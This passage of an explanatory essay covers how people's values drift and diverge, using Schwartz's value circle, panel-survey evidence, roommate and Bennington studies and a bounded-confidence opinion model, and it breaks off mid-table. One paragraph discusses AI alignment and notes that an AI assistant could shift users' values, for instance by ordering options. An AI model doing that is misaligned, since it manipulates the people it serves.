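# Value drift and radicalisation: how people's values change and diverge, and why this is hard to control

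## What is value drift, and what is it not?

Value drift is lasting change in a person's values, the broad views about what matters in life that guide choices across many situations. For example, a devout student may lose all interest in religion by forty, or a carefree one may come to put safety first. Psychologists have long studied this as "value change", and sociologists and political scientists have tracked it in whole populations. The word "drift" came later. Marisa Jurczyk, who wrote an undergraduate thesis on the subject, traced it as far as she could to writing about AI safety by rationalists, an online community interested in clear reasoning. Effective altruists, who use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, then adopted it. How common value drift seems depends a good deal on how one defines it.

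Take Lena, a teacher who goes on holiday by train because she cares about the natural world. That care is a value. Her support for a tax on air fares is an attitude, a favourable or unfavourable view of one particular thing. When she picks the night train over the flight, she shows a preference, which is a ranking of options. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes values from attitudes in much the same way in *Basic Human Values*, where he describes values as abstract goals that reach beyond any single action or situation and that each person ranks by importance. Attitudes partly follow from values. Among more than 35,000 people who answered the European Social Survey in 2002–3, those who gave more weight to tolerance and pleasure were more inclined to agree that gay people should live as they wish, while those who gave more weight to tradition and conformity were less inclined to.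 Bardi and Goodwin argue in *The Dual Route to Value Change* that values should also be harder to change than attitudes because they are more closely tied to a person's sense of self.

Suppose Lena's friend Jonas starts out with much the same outlook. Over ten years, Lena comes to care less about nature and more about comfort, while Jonas comes to care about nature above everything else. Both have drifted, and they have also diverged, because their values are now further apart. This can happen without either of them becoming an extremist. Radicalisation is movement towards extremism, in belief or in conduct. Jonas radicalises cognitively if he comes to think that airline staff deserve violence, and behaviourally if he moves towards committing it. Many people who radicalise cognitively never do so behaviourally.

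### Ten values in a circle

Most research on the subject uses Schwartz's list of ten basic values. An October 2025 editorial, *Research on value development in the school context*, describes his theory as the most researched in the field. He derives the ten values from three things every human group has to manage: people's bodily needs, coordination between people, and the group's survival. The table lists the values in their order around a circle, so the last row is next to the first.

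| Value | What it aims at | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty and excitement | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Shared by openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control of people and resources | Self-enhancement |
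| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking their rules | Conservation |
| Tradition | Keeping the customs of a culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The good of the people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The good of all people, and of nature | Self-transcendence |

Schwartz admits that it is impossible to settle for good whether ten is the right number of values. But when researchers in 18 countries added items they thought the questionnaire lacked, every added item fitted one of the existing ten values.

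How the values are arranged matters more here than which ones are listed. Neighbouring values on the circle share a motive, while values on opposite sides motivate opposite acts. An employee whose boss asks for something objectionable can comply, which serves conformity, or refuse, which serves self-direction. Lena's care for nature falls under universalism, and it will trouble her most when it conflicts with a value on the opposite side of the circle, for example if she is offered a promotion that requires weekly flights.

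If the circle describes real tensions, raising one value should lower its opposite, even when nobody has mentioned the opposite. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues tested this in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (2009) by making people dissatisfied with how well one of their values fit their picture of themselves as moral or competent. People tend to relieve this discomfort by rating the value higher. Other values with the same motive rose as well, values with the opposing motive fell, and those at right angles on the circle did not change.

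Outside the laboratory the pattern is looser. In *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, Bardi, Lee and colleagues followed four groups, including two of British students and one of 811 pupils in Germany and neighbouring countries, who were followed over one school year. Changes in the ten values roughly matched the circle's predictions, but among the pupils the two main dimensions accounted for only 36% of the variation in change. In one of the student groups, the neighbouring values of stimulation and hedonism moved in opposite directions. The scoring also favours the theory a little, because the team followed standard practice and subtracted each person's average rating from their individual ratings, so a rise in one value has to come with a fall elsewhere. The scoring doesn't determine which values fall, though, and the circle predicted that fairly well. *Between- and within-person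 structures of value traits and value states* objects that most tests of the circle compare people with one another, and that the structure within one person may differ. About the strongest claim the evidence supports is that a rise in one value tends to lower its opposite.

### Four things that look like drift

One summer Lena books a flight. On a questionnaire that same month, she rates protecting the environment at 5, down from 6 the year before. Value drift is one possible explanation, but there are at least four others.

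She may simply have answered carelessly, or after a bad day. Bardi and Goodwin define value change as any change in a person's rating or ranking of a value, temporary or long-term, and by that definition her 5 already counts. But they expect most such changes to fade. People seldom think about their values, so after a single unsettling event they go on living by their old ones, and a lasting change usually takes repeated events pushing in the same direction. Two answers a year apart aren't enough to distinguish a temporary change from a trend, though a third and fourth would help.

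Or she may have learned that the night train runs on diesel and half empty, and worked out that the flight pollutes no more than the train. She has the same goal but a new view of how to reach it.

The third possibility is that her circumstances changed. If the train fare has doubled, or her school has cut the holiday by a week, the same values can produce a different booking. A rough test for this case and the previous one is to restore the old facts or circumstances and see whether she returns to the train. If she does, her values did not change. Circumstances can also affect people's answers to the questionnaire. Finnish pupils and students rated security higher after the attacks of 11 September 2001 than matched groups had before them, and the ratings later returned to their earlier level. The test gets less reliable with time because people who live long enough under new conditions may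 adapt their values to them. Schwartz cites evidence that people in jobs with a lot of freedom come to value self-direction more.

The last explanation is the hardest to separate from drift. Lena's father has fallen ill a thousand miles away, and she flies to be with him. She always cared more about her family than about emissions, but the two had not conflicted until this summer. Schwartz (2022) writes that a value affects conduct when it is both important to the person and relevant to the situation, so a change in relevance alone can change what someone does. In Jurczyk's example, someone lives frugally in order to give more to charity. When their best friends propose an expensive trip, they may for a while think much more about friendship and adventure than about frugality. If the old order of priorities returns after the trip, the person's values have barely changed. If friendship and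 adventure stay on top in one situation after another, that is drift, even though the person has neither lost a value nor gained one. This follows from Schwartz's theory, because Schwartz measures how important values are relative to one another.

### How effective altruists use the term

Jurczyk, who interviewed eighteen effective altruists, calls a lasting reordering of this kind *hierarchical* drift. *Transformative* drift is the gain or loss of a value altogether, as when Lena stops caring about nature at all. The values that change can also be abstract, such as happiness or the absence of suffering, or concrete, such as the causes of animal welfare or global health. (Some concrete values are close to what psychologists call attitudes.) If Lena gave up her campaign against flying and spent her weekends restoring wetlands instead, her concrete values would have drifted, but her abstract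 value would be intact. Lasting commitment may even usually involve this kind of change. Jurczyk cites a study of "moral exemplars" by Anne Colby and William Damon, who found that people who stayed morally motivated kept the general aim of helping others and changed their ideas of how to do it.

The community also uses the term "lifestyle drift" for changes in behaviour without a change in values, such as the more expensive ticket and the shorter holiday.

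The EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, defines value drift as change in the values of an individual or a community, and adds that it can be desirable. Joey Savoie, in *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift*, uses the term more narrowly, to mean becoming less motivated to do altruistic things. He excludes switching from one cause to another, and his definition also leaves out a selfish person becoming generous. The narrow definition suits the practical worry about whether someone who plans to give in twenty years will still want to. It fits the evidence less well, because Savoie's figures on how many of his acquaintances fell away are based on their giving and involvement rather than their motivation. A person who takes a pay cut to work for a charity may give less money while caring just as much.

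### Drift can be an improvement

Anyone who has come to regret an old prejudice has experienced value drift, and most people would call that moral learning. One of Jurczyk's interviewees said they had drifted and were glad of it. They had come to value health and sanity much more without, on the whole, valuing the movement less.

One way to distinguish welcome drift from unwelcome drift is by its cause. When Jurczyk (2019) raised the question on a forum in *Is value drift net-positive, net-negative, or neither?*, a commenter, Larks, offered four cases: a person thinks hard about two conflicting values and decides between them; a blow to the head alters someone's personality; years of propaganda wear a person down; or someone half-consciously adopts an opinion because it carries status. The person's earlier self would endorse only the first. Larks thought the first was rare and suspected that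 most apparent examples of it were really due to propaganda or status. That is a guess without data, but sorting changes by cause is useful because it doesn't require knowing which values are correct. Judging the outcome directly is harder because, as Jurczyk points out, people think well of whatever values they hold at the time. This makes a person poorly placed to judge, either before or after the change, whether it is for the better.

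This also matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want. Developers commonly train these systems on records of people's choices, such as which of two answers someone preferred, and the training treats those choices as a fixed target. A travel assistant trained on Lena's old bookings would keep offering her trains, and it couldn't tell from her one flight whether she flew because her father was sick or because her values had changed. It could also change her values by listing some options first. In *The Value Change Problem*, Nora Ammann argues that because human values are malleable and AI systems can affect how they develop, alignment has to prevent those systems both from changing values illegitimately and from obstructing legitimate change.

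### Measuring change in a group

Researchers mostly measure values with questionnaires. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) describes two standard ones. In one, people rate more than fifty terms, such as "equality", as guiding principles in their lives. In the other, which is easier for children, they read short portraits of imaginary people and say how similar they are to them. Researchers then summarise the answers in a number, and the usual summary numbers measure different things. Suppose Lena, Jonas and three friends rate, from 0 to 10, how much protecting nature matters to them compared with everything else in life. The last three columns show three possible results for the second year.

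| | First year | All rise | Two trade places | Group spreads out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Lena | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Omar | 5 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Jonas | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Ruth | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Average | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Correlation with first year | | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

*Mean-level change* is change in the group's average, and only the "all rise" column shows it. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers express this change as a fraction of the *standard deviation* (s.d.), a measure of how spread out people are. They calculate the s.d. by squaring each person's distance from the average, averaging the squares and taking the square root. In the first year the squares are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, their average is 2, and the square root is about 1.4, so a one-point rise is about 0.7 s.d.

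*Rank-order stability* is the correlation between the two years. It equals 1 when everyone keeps their place relative to the others and drops towards 0 as the old order disappears. When Ana and Omar trade places, it falls to 0.6, although the average stays the same.

The last column matters most for divergence. The gap between Lena and Jonas has doubled, from two points to four, but only the standard deviation shows this. The average is unchanged and the correlation is perfect, so a reader given only those two figures would think nothing had happened.

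Measurement noise also lowers real correlations. Bardi and Goodwin warn that tradition may look less stable than universalism merely because the usual questionnaire measures it less reliably. For people with no particular upheaval in their lives, Bardi and colleagues cite correlations of around .90 over a month and around .60 over two years. If hardly anyone's values really change within a month, the one-month correlation falls short of 1 mostly because of noise, and dividing .60 by .90 gives a better estimate of two-year stability, about .67. The German pupils they studied changed in both senses. Over nine months, the correlations for the ten values ranged from .58 to .68, and the average shifted towards power and achievement and away from benevolence and universalism. The largest shift, for power, was roughly 0.2 standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistic.

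## How much do adults' values change?

The German pupils were still growing up. It is harder to establish whether adults' values change, because changes in their survey answers often don't last. Suppose an interviewer asks Lena every two years how strongly she supports a tax on air fares, on a scale from 0 to 10. She answers 8 the first time and 4 the second. If she has changed her mind, her third answer should be close to 4. But her usual answer may be about 6, and she may have answered 8 because she had just watched a documentary about glaciers and 4 because she had just paid for a holiday.

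Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, turned these two possibilities into models. In the *active updating model*, a person's answer is their previous answer plus the effect of whatever has happened since, so a change lasts until something else shifts it. In the *settled dispositions model*, the answer is a fixed personal baseline plus a temporary disturbance, so changes fade. Someone with a settled disposition may still give a different answer every time, as long as the answers scatter around the same point.

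If adults keep updating their views, then friends, campaigns and events can change a country's opinions within a few years. If their views are settled, opinion changes mainly because older people die and younger people with different views take their place.

### Telling the models apart

It takes a third answer to tell which model fits. If people update, the latest answer already contains everything worth knowing, and the one before it adds nothing. If they are settled, the first answer is as good a guide to the third as the second is, because both are noisy readings of the same baseline. Kiley and Vaisey put both possibilities into one equation:

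E(y₃) = α + φβ·y₂ + (1 − φ)β·y₁

The person's three answers are y₁, y₂ and y₃, and E(y₃) is the best prediction of the third. The constant α sets the general level. The coefficient β shows how well the earlier answers predict the third, and would be 0 if people answered at random. φ is the share of that predictive weight given to the second answer, with the rest going to the first. A fixed baseline implies that φ is near 0.5, so both answers count about equally, while updating implies that φ is near 1, so almost all the weight is on the second.

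Suppose answers two years apart correlate at 0.6, and the overall spread of answers stays the same. With a fixed baseline, the length of the gap makes no difference, so answers four years apart also correlate at 0.6. With pure updating, the correlation weakens at every step, so over four years it falls to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Putting these correlations into the equation gives φ = 0.5 and β = 0.75 for the fixed baseline, and φ = 1 and β = 0.6 for updating. If the average answer in the sample is 5, the fixed-baseline model predicts that Lena's third answer will be 5.75, and the updating model predicts 4.4.

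The US General Social Survey interviewed three groups of adults three times each, at two-year intervals, between 2006 and 2014. Kiley and Vaisey applied their equation to 183 of its questions, on subjects from churchgoing to free speech. They estimated φ at between 0.5 and 0.6 for most of the questions, and found no sign of updating for 75.

One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes were temporary, about half of the 257, or 129 people, would repeat their new answer at the third interview, because for them the first answer had been the temporary one. In fact, 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the surplus of 18, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. This is a little low, because the expected 129 already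 include half of any people who changed their minds for good. Correcting for this gives about 37 people, or 1.6%. Both estimates are small, even though this question showed more updating than three-quarters of the others.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, repeated the exercise with a method that checks each model against all three answers instead of only the third. Across 536 datasets, one for each question in each group, settled dispositions fitted better in 71% and active updating in 16%, and the rest were too close to call. Among the questions that all three groups answered, 69 came out as settled in every group and three as updating in every group. (A later sentence in the paper mistakenly credits the 69 to active updating.) The three were reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home, none of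 which is a value or an attitude. The gun result is reassuring about the method, because a gun stays in the house until its owner gets rid of it, and a sound test should detect that persistence.

### When Americans did update

Some of the strongest signs of updating came from questions whose subject had changed. For confidence in the leadership of the federal executive, φ was 0.95 in the group whose interviews spanned the change of president between 2008 and 2010, and 0.57 in the group interviewed only during Barack Obama's presidency. Like Lena's reaction to a doubled train fare, the first group's updating isn't evidence of drift, because people were judging a different administration.

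Gay rights are a better example, because people's answers to all six questions on the subject showed lasting change, while leading politicians in both parties were changing their position. National opinion on marijuana was also moving in those years, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute that mostly to younger people replacing older ones. Changes in public behaviour, such as churchgoing or party membership, also lasted better than changes in private opinions. Kiley and Vaisey think this is because a new congregation or a new set of friends makes it easier to keep up the change.

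Of the 108 questions with any sign of updating, only 22 showed a consistent age difference. Younger adults updated more on 14 of these, and older adults on the other eight. The signs of updating disappeared after the age of 30 for general trust in other people and for where people placed themselves on the scale from liberal to conservative.

Even so, this evidence that adults' dispositions are settled has limits. The tests cover only four years of adult life. They look for any lasting change but can't estimate how many people make one, so they can easily miss a few converts. In the 2021 analysis, the results for 58 questions favoured settled dispositions in one group and updating in another. Kiley and Vaisey also point out that their equation misses certain changes by design. If the whole population moves the same way, α absorbs the shift. If the group spreads out as Lena's friends did, β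 absorbs the change and φ stays the same, so a population could polarise in this way and still look settled.

### Longer panels find more change, but not much more

In *Change in personal culture over the life course*, Lersch (2023) analysed 428 measures from six surveys in five countries. Some of the surveys had followed people for decades. Lersch's model, which gives each person a starting level and a straight-line trend with yearly fluctuations around it, fitted best for 297 of the measures. A model of settled dispositions fitted best for 112, and a model of active updating fitted best for none. Lersch concluded that people change persistently throughout their lives.

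These results are closer to Kiley and Vaisey's than they appear. Kiley and Vaisey had also found some updating on most questions, and the lasting changes Lersch found were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues (2023) attribute the dispute to both sides having asked whether people change. With enough people and enough years, researchers will find that somebody has changed on almost anything, so it is more useful to ask how much people change compared with how much they already differed.

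Edelmann and colleagues pooled 609 items from seven surveys and split the variance in answers into three parts. Lasting differences between people usually made up 55–70% of it, lasting change within people 3–8%, and fluctuation or error the remaining 22–37%. Excluding fluctuation and error, lasting change accounted for 9.4% of the variance on the median item and at most 26% on any item. Life satisfaction, personal finances and confidence in particular leaders were among the subjects that showed the most lasting change, while religious identification and views on gender roles showed very little.

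The measure also shows differences between questions that the earlier tests had classed together as "updating". Lasting change made up 16% of the lasting variation in confidence in the press, but 5% in confidence in religious leaders. On more than 80% of the American questions, change played a smaller part among college graduates than among other people. In a revised version of the paper, the team writes that sociologists of culture have converged on the view that lasting change in adulthood is mostly slow.

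I would not read the 9.4% as the share of people's outlook that adult life accounts for, though, and neither does the team. *Lasting differences* include the effects of everything that happened to people before the survey began. If a woman of sixty changed her mind about religion at thirty, that change counts as a difference between her and other people. The method also uses each person's position halfway through the survey as the baseline, so someone who moves steadily is never further from it than half the total distance they travel. Because the trends are straight lines, someone who moves away for ten years and then comes back looks like they are fluctuating.

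### Which values move, and at what age

Most of the questions so far concern attitudes and habits. Opinions about policy are particularly unstable. Dias (2025), in *Are Principled Opinions More Likely to Stick?*, found that people in a German election survey repeated their previous answer to a policy question only a little over half the time, after an average gap of about seven months. Basic values were more stable than most policy opinions, but opinions rooted in a person's values were only modestly more likely to last. An opinion that matched the position of the person's party usually lasted even if it conflicted with the person's values.

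Older people give more weight to security and tradition than younger people do, and less to excitement. *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) describes a recent example, Andrés Gvirtz and colleagues' analysis of an online survey of 80,814 people. But comparing people of 25 with people of 65 can't show whether the older group changed or was different from the start. To find out, researchers have to follow the same people for a long time, and few have.

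*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed Dutch people for twelve years. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) used the same survey with a larger sample and a different statistical model. Smallenbroek and colleagues used two German surveys, one of the general population and one of peace activists. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues, 2025) studied high-school students in the years just before adulthood.

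| Study | People | Followed for | Gained importance | Lost importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vecchione and colleagues | 465 students, aged 15–18 | 3 years | Power over others, care for nature | Benevolence, stimulation, hedonism, concern for one's public image |
| Leijen and colleagues | 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16–84 at the start | 12 years | Universalism, security, self-direction | Stimulation, power |
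| Smallenbroek and Stanciu | 10,860 Dutch people, aged 25–70 | Up to 11 years | Universalism, hedonism | Stimulation, achievement |
| Smallenbroek and colleagues, population | 7,833 Germans, about 21 at the start | Up to 26 years | Conservation, self-transcendence | Openness to change, self-enhancement |
| Smallenbroek and colleagues, activists | 242 Germans, about 28 at the start | 18 years | Conservation, self-transcendence | Self-enhancement |

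The adult studies broadly agree that novelty and status become less important to people, while safety and the welfare of others become more important. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) followed 3,962 adults in New Zealand for three years and found that openness to change also declined. The students' values moved partly the other way, towards power and away from benevolence, much like those of the younger German pupils.

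Adults' values change most when they are young. In the German population survey, values changed most between the mid-twenties and the mid-thirties, when many people are starting careers and families, and levelled off by the late forties. In the Dutch study, the youngest generation, born from 1980 onwards, changed most, with its rating of stimulation falling by roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. The oldest generation hardly changed. Hedonism, achievement and conformity did not change significantly in any generation. The young cared more about pleasure than the old, but since neither group's rating of it changed significantly over the twelve years, this looks like a difference between generations and not an effect of ageing.

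An average can also hide opposite changes. Smallenbroek and Stanciu found no overall change in benevolence or conformity, because both rose among younger adults and fell among older ones. Something similar can happen within a single value. In the survey that Setionago describes, older people put more weight on respect but less on behaving properly, and the usual scoring counts both as conformity.

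All these studies have weaknesses. Leijen and colleagues kept only the people who had answered in all seven rounds, about a quarter of those who started, and just 106 of them belonged to the youngest generation. The reanalysis includes people who dropped out, but has only about three answers per person. The two Dutch teams disagree on whether self-direction rises and whether hedonism is stable. Leijen and colleagues also attribute the gaps between young and old mostly to generation, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu attribute them mostly to age. More data won't fully settle this, because a person's age is the date minus their year of birth, so no method can separate the effects of age, generation and date without extra assumptions.

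Only 22% of participants in the German population survey gave answers across the whole 26 years, so its long curves combine answers from different people. The survey also measured conservation by asking how important a happy partnership and having children were. People tend to rate these as more important at 35 than at 21, and I doubt that the answers are good evidence of their respect for tradition. However, the activists answered questions closer to Schwartz's, and conservation rose among them too.

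### What "mostly stable" leaves room for

Adults' values change very little each year. Smallenbroek and Stanciu estimate that the fastest change, the rise in universalism, is about 0.02 standard deviations a year, or a little more than 0.2 over eleven years. The German pupils' power values changed by about as much in nine months. But small changes in the same direction add up. Between the ages of about 21 and 45, the German population's average for openness to change fell by 0.43 points on a four-point scale, or about 0.7 of the initial standard deviation.

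A shift in the average can't explain why Lena and Jonas grow apart, though. Differences between individuals matter more for that, and they are large. Leijen and colleagues compared each person's ranking of nine values in 2008 with the same person's ranking in 2020. The median correlation was 0.70, so a typical person kept much the same priorities. For a quarter of the sample it was below 0.47, and a few people nearly reversed their order. Some of these people will have answered carelessly, and a careless answer has more effect on the scores for stimulation and power, which the survey measured with one question each. But carelessness alone is unlikely to explain why the average correlation was 0.48 in the youngest generation and 0.64 among the baby boomers.

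The German activists varied a lot too. Their individual trends had a standard deviation of about 0.17, while the average trend was 0.13 for conservation and smaller for self-transcendence and self-enhancement. With that much variation, a fair number of them must have moved against the average trend. Their openness to change dipped in their thirties and returned to its old level by their mid-forties, so a study that measured it only before and after the dip would have missed the change. Lersch found that lasting changes vary more from person to person in younger generations, which suggests that such differences may be growing.

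The Dutch figures allow a rough estimate of how far people move relative to one another. Ratings of the same value one to three years apart correlated at 0.53 on average. With perfectly fixed baselines, ratings twelve years apart would correlate at 0.53 as well, while pure updating over the six gaps would leave a correlation of about 0.02. The actual figure was 0.44. This is far closer to the settled model, but it is also what one would see if values moved slowly underneath a lot of noise. Correcting for noise as before, by dividing 0.44 by 0.53, gives a twelve-year stability of about 0.83. (The true figure is probably a little lower, because some real change happens within the short gaps.)

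If changes roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.83 over twelve years implies that on any one value about one person in ten moves by more than a standard deviation relative to everyone else. It also implies that two people who start with the same score will end up, on average, more than half as far apart as two strangers. The spread of the whole population need not grow, because other pairs who started far apart move closer together. So two friends who once agreed can end up with noticeably different priorities, even if most people stay close to where they were.

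## How do other people change a person's values, and why does this not make everyone alike?

Friends tend to have similar values and politics, but this similarity alone doesn't show that they changed one another's values. Suppose that five years from now, neither Lena nor any of her friends ever flies. Her friends may have persuaded her, which is *influence*. Or she may have looked for people who already agreed with her and lost touch with the others, which is *selection*. Or a single campaign may have won over the whole town, with the friends having no effect on one another. A survey of Lena and her friends would give the same result in all three cases.

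Following people over time only partly helps to tell influence from selection. If Lena joins a climate group in March and gives up flying in June, the group may have changed her mind, or she may have joined because she was already changing it. In *Neither influence nor selection*, Wang, Lizardo and Hachen (2020) tried to separate the two with a statistical model of 679 students at the University of Notre Dame, using phone records to see who was in touch with whom. The students' political positions were very stable over four semesters, and neither influence nor selection seemed to explain the changes that did occur. Party loyalty predicted those changes best, with Republicans becoming more conservative. But the researchers counted even a single call or text as a tie, so ties to acquaintances could easily have hidden the effect of a few close friends.

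Random assignment gives a cleaner test of whether companions change a person's views. If a university allocates rooms by lottery, conservative students are as likely as liberal ones to get a liberal roommate. If students' views at the end of the year still depend on what their roommates thought at the start, the reason can't be students choosing like-minded roommates. It also can't be anything that happened to both roommates during the year, because the roommates' starting views were recorded beforehand.

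### What roommates do to each other

The political scientist Logan Strother and four colleagues came close to this design in 2009–10, with 1,641 first-year students at two American universities. The universities assigned the rooms, considering practical preferences such as location and smoking (Ellwood, 2021, *College students' political views shift closer to their roommates' views over time*). The students placed themselves on a five-point scale from far left to far right in August, before moving in, and again in the spring.

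About three-quarters of the students gave the same answer both times. Of the 24% who changed, slightly more moved right than left. Basken (2020), in *US students come round to room-mates’ political views*, reports that the share calling themselves liberal or far left fell from 47% to 44%, while the conservative or far-right share rose from 18% to 19%. Roommates did matter, though. Strother (2021), in *College roommates influence each other’s political ideology*, writes that students tended to move a little towards their roommate's politics, whether the roommate was more conservative or more liberal than they were.

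According to Basken, more than three-quarters of the students whose roommate had different politics didn't change at all, and more than three-quarters of those who did change moved towards the roommate. If both figures were exactly three-quarters, about 19 in every 100 such students would have moved towards their roommate and 6 away. These figures exaggerate the influence. A student on the far left can only move right, and any roommate who disagrees with them is also to their right, so even careless answers would often look like influence. The better evidence is that the roommate's first answer still predicted a student's second answer when the team held the student's own first answer constant. The study's title calls the influence "modest but significant". The team had only two answers from each student, so they couldn't tell how much of the change lasted.

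The lack of a leftward shift may be specific to the first year or to those universities. *Do Faculty Affect Student Partisanship?* (Baum, Endara and Paulson, 2026) found that the share of liberals at one selective state university rose from 61% to 69% during college. It compared students who took the same course under different instructors, and found that the instructors' party made no difference to the students' party at the end of college. Liberal classmates had a small effect. *Do the political attitudes of students change during their time in higher education?* (2022) found that students moved 0.2 points to the left on a scale from 0 to 10 between their first and third years. This is a fifth of the gap between people with and without higher education, so much of that gap must have other causes, such as who goes to university.

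A roommate's influence on whether someone votes can outlast their year together. Gomez and Pietryka (2025), in *Parents, Peers and Political Participation*, studied 225 pairs of randomly assigned roommates at Florida State University. They counted the pairs in which both students voted or neither did, then reshuffled the students into imaginary pairs 10,000 times to see how many matches would occur by chance. The strictest version of the test swapped students only with others of the same sex who had chosen the same hall and type of suite. In November 2016, when the roommates had known each other for about three months, the real pairs matched 3 percentage points more often than expected by chance, a difference that could have been luck. Two years later the difference was 5 points, which was probably too large to be luck. By 2020 the team could no longer detect a difference.

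Voting is a habit, though, not a value, and roommates seem to have less effect on opinions. In a 2005 dissertation described by Gomez and Pietryka, David Nickerson asked randomly assigned roommates about a wide range of subjects and found that the pairing had changed their answers to only two political questions. None of these studies measured values directly. If values are harder to change than attitudes, as Bardi and Goodwin argue, a year with a roommate should affect values even less than it affects opinions.

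### Bennington

A whole college may change a student's values more than one roommate does. From 1935 the psychologist Theodore Newcomb followed the political attitudes of students at Bennington, a new women's college in Vermont. Most came from wealthy, conservative homes, and more than two-thirds of their parents were Republicans. In *Theodore Mead Newcomb*, a memoir of his colleague, Converse writes that the students became steadily more liberal over their years at the college. Those who were most involved in college life and most respected by the other students changed most.

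Newcomb studied the same women again around 1960, when they were middle-aged. Their views had changed very little since graduation, and liberal views formed at Bennington had lasted as well as those the women arrived with. When Newcomb died in 1984, he and the social psychologist Duane Alwin had nearly finished another round of interviews, with about 400 planned, according to the grant summary on Grantome. Fifty years after college, most of the women still held liberal views.

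The company the women kept afterwards helped them stay liberal. Newcomb found that those who stayed liberal had often married men who shared their politics, and their friends tended to agree with them too. Gomez and Pietryka, citing Alwin's book on the last round, add that many of the women had settled in liberal communities, and that those who went back to their home communities were more likely to return to their old politics. Selection and influence therefore worked together, as the college changed the women's views and they then chose surroundings in which the new views were easy to keep.

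That is the usual reading, but students were not assigned to Bennington at random. They were there during the Depression and the New Deal, when many other Americans were also moving left. Newcomb also surveyed students at Skidmore and Williams, which helps to separate the college's effect from the national trend. But women who chose a new, experimental college may have been readier to change than students elsewhere, so the comparison can't settle how much of the change Bennington caused. Newcomb was not a detached observer either, since Converse mentions that he organised political groups among the students. The causation behind the finding about respected students could also run the other way, because students at a liberal college may come to respect those who turn liberal.

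Bennington women may also have been unusually open to influence. In Gomez and Pietryka's study, roommates affected women's turnout in 2016 but not men's, although this difference had largely disappeared two years later. The stability of the Bennington women's politics after 1960 may not be unusual, since the panel surveys in the previous section suggest that most people's politics settle by about 30. *Gender differential effect of college on political orientation* (2023) reports that changes during college also tend to last in later research, but that studies disagree on how far college causes them.

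### Five ways in

Bardi and Goodwin propose five processes, or "facilitators of value change", through which a college or a friend could change someone's values. Some need no conscious thought, while others take effort.

In *priming*, the process that requires the least, a value may grow stronger without the person noticing because it keeps coming to mind. For example, a student who hears about unemployment at dinner every night will often think about equality. In *adaptation*, she adjusts to what her new surroundings reward or make possible. In *identification*, she comes to see herself as part of a group, or wants to be like someone in it, and adopts their values. A recruit to an extremist group may do the same.

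The other two involve more deliberate thought. *Consistency maintenance* starts when she notices a mismatch. Perhaps she thinks of herself as fair but has never cared what the college pays its cooks. She can remove the discomfort by caring more, which is the reaction Maio and colleagues produced in their experiment. In *direct persuasion*, someone gives her reasons to hold a value and she accepts them.

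In practice the five are hard to tell apart. At Bennington, the most involved students changed most. This looks like identification, but it could equally be adaptation, because a student who hoped to become a leader at a liberal college had good reason to fit in. The roommate studies show that roommates influence each other, but not how. Gomez and Pietryka point out that a student may vote because her roommate tells her where the polling station is, or because she would be embarrassed not to.

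### How influence can drive people apart

One likely reason people's views still differ is that they are influenced mainly by those whose views are already fairly close to their own. If everyone moved a little towards all the people around them, the whole population should end up with the same views, because chains of acquaintance link everyone.

Some of the best evidence comes from Sciences Po, a French university with a very political student body. Before term starts, it sorts new students alphabetically into groups of about sixteen for a week of games and tours. In *Friendship Networks and Political Opinions*, Algan, Dalvit and colleagues (2025) surveyed the 2013 intake in March 2014. On a ten-point left-right scale, the political positions of two students from the same group were 0.16 points closer than those of two students from different groups. The average gap was 1.93 points.

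That small effect is an average over all pairs who shared a group, and the week turned only some of them into friends. Sharing a group raised the chance of friendship by 17 percentage points. If the groups affected politics only through these friendships, each friendship must have narrowed the gap by about 0.16 ÷ 0.17, or nearly a whole point. In the published version, Algan, Dalvit and colleagues (2026) put the effect at 44% of the average gap. But the groups may not have worked only through friendship, because a week together might also affect people who never become friends.

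Friendship did most for pairs whose politics had been similar before they arrived. These friends tended to join the same political associations, which gave them more chances to influence each other. Among pairs who had started far apart, friendship had no significant effect. (The students reported their earlier views from memory, so some may have been wrong about how close they had been.)

Researchers who simulate opinions call a rule like this *bounded confidence*. Each person pays attention only to opinions within a certain distance, ε, of their own. In a simple version, everyone moves at each step to the average of the opinions within that distance, including their own:

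xᵢ(t + 1) = the average of all xⱼ(t) for which |xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)| ≤ ε

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion at step t. The table shows the rule applied to six people with opinions between 0 and 1, first with a small ε and then with a larger one.

| Person | Start | ε = 0.25, step 1 | ε = 0.65, step 1 | ε = 0.65, step 2 | ε = 0.65, step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
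| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.725 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
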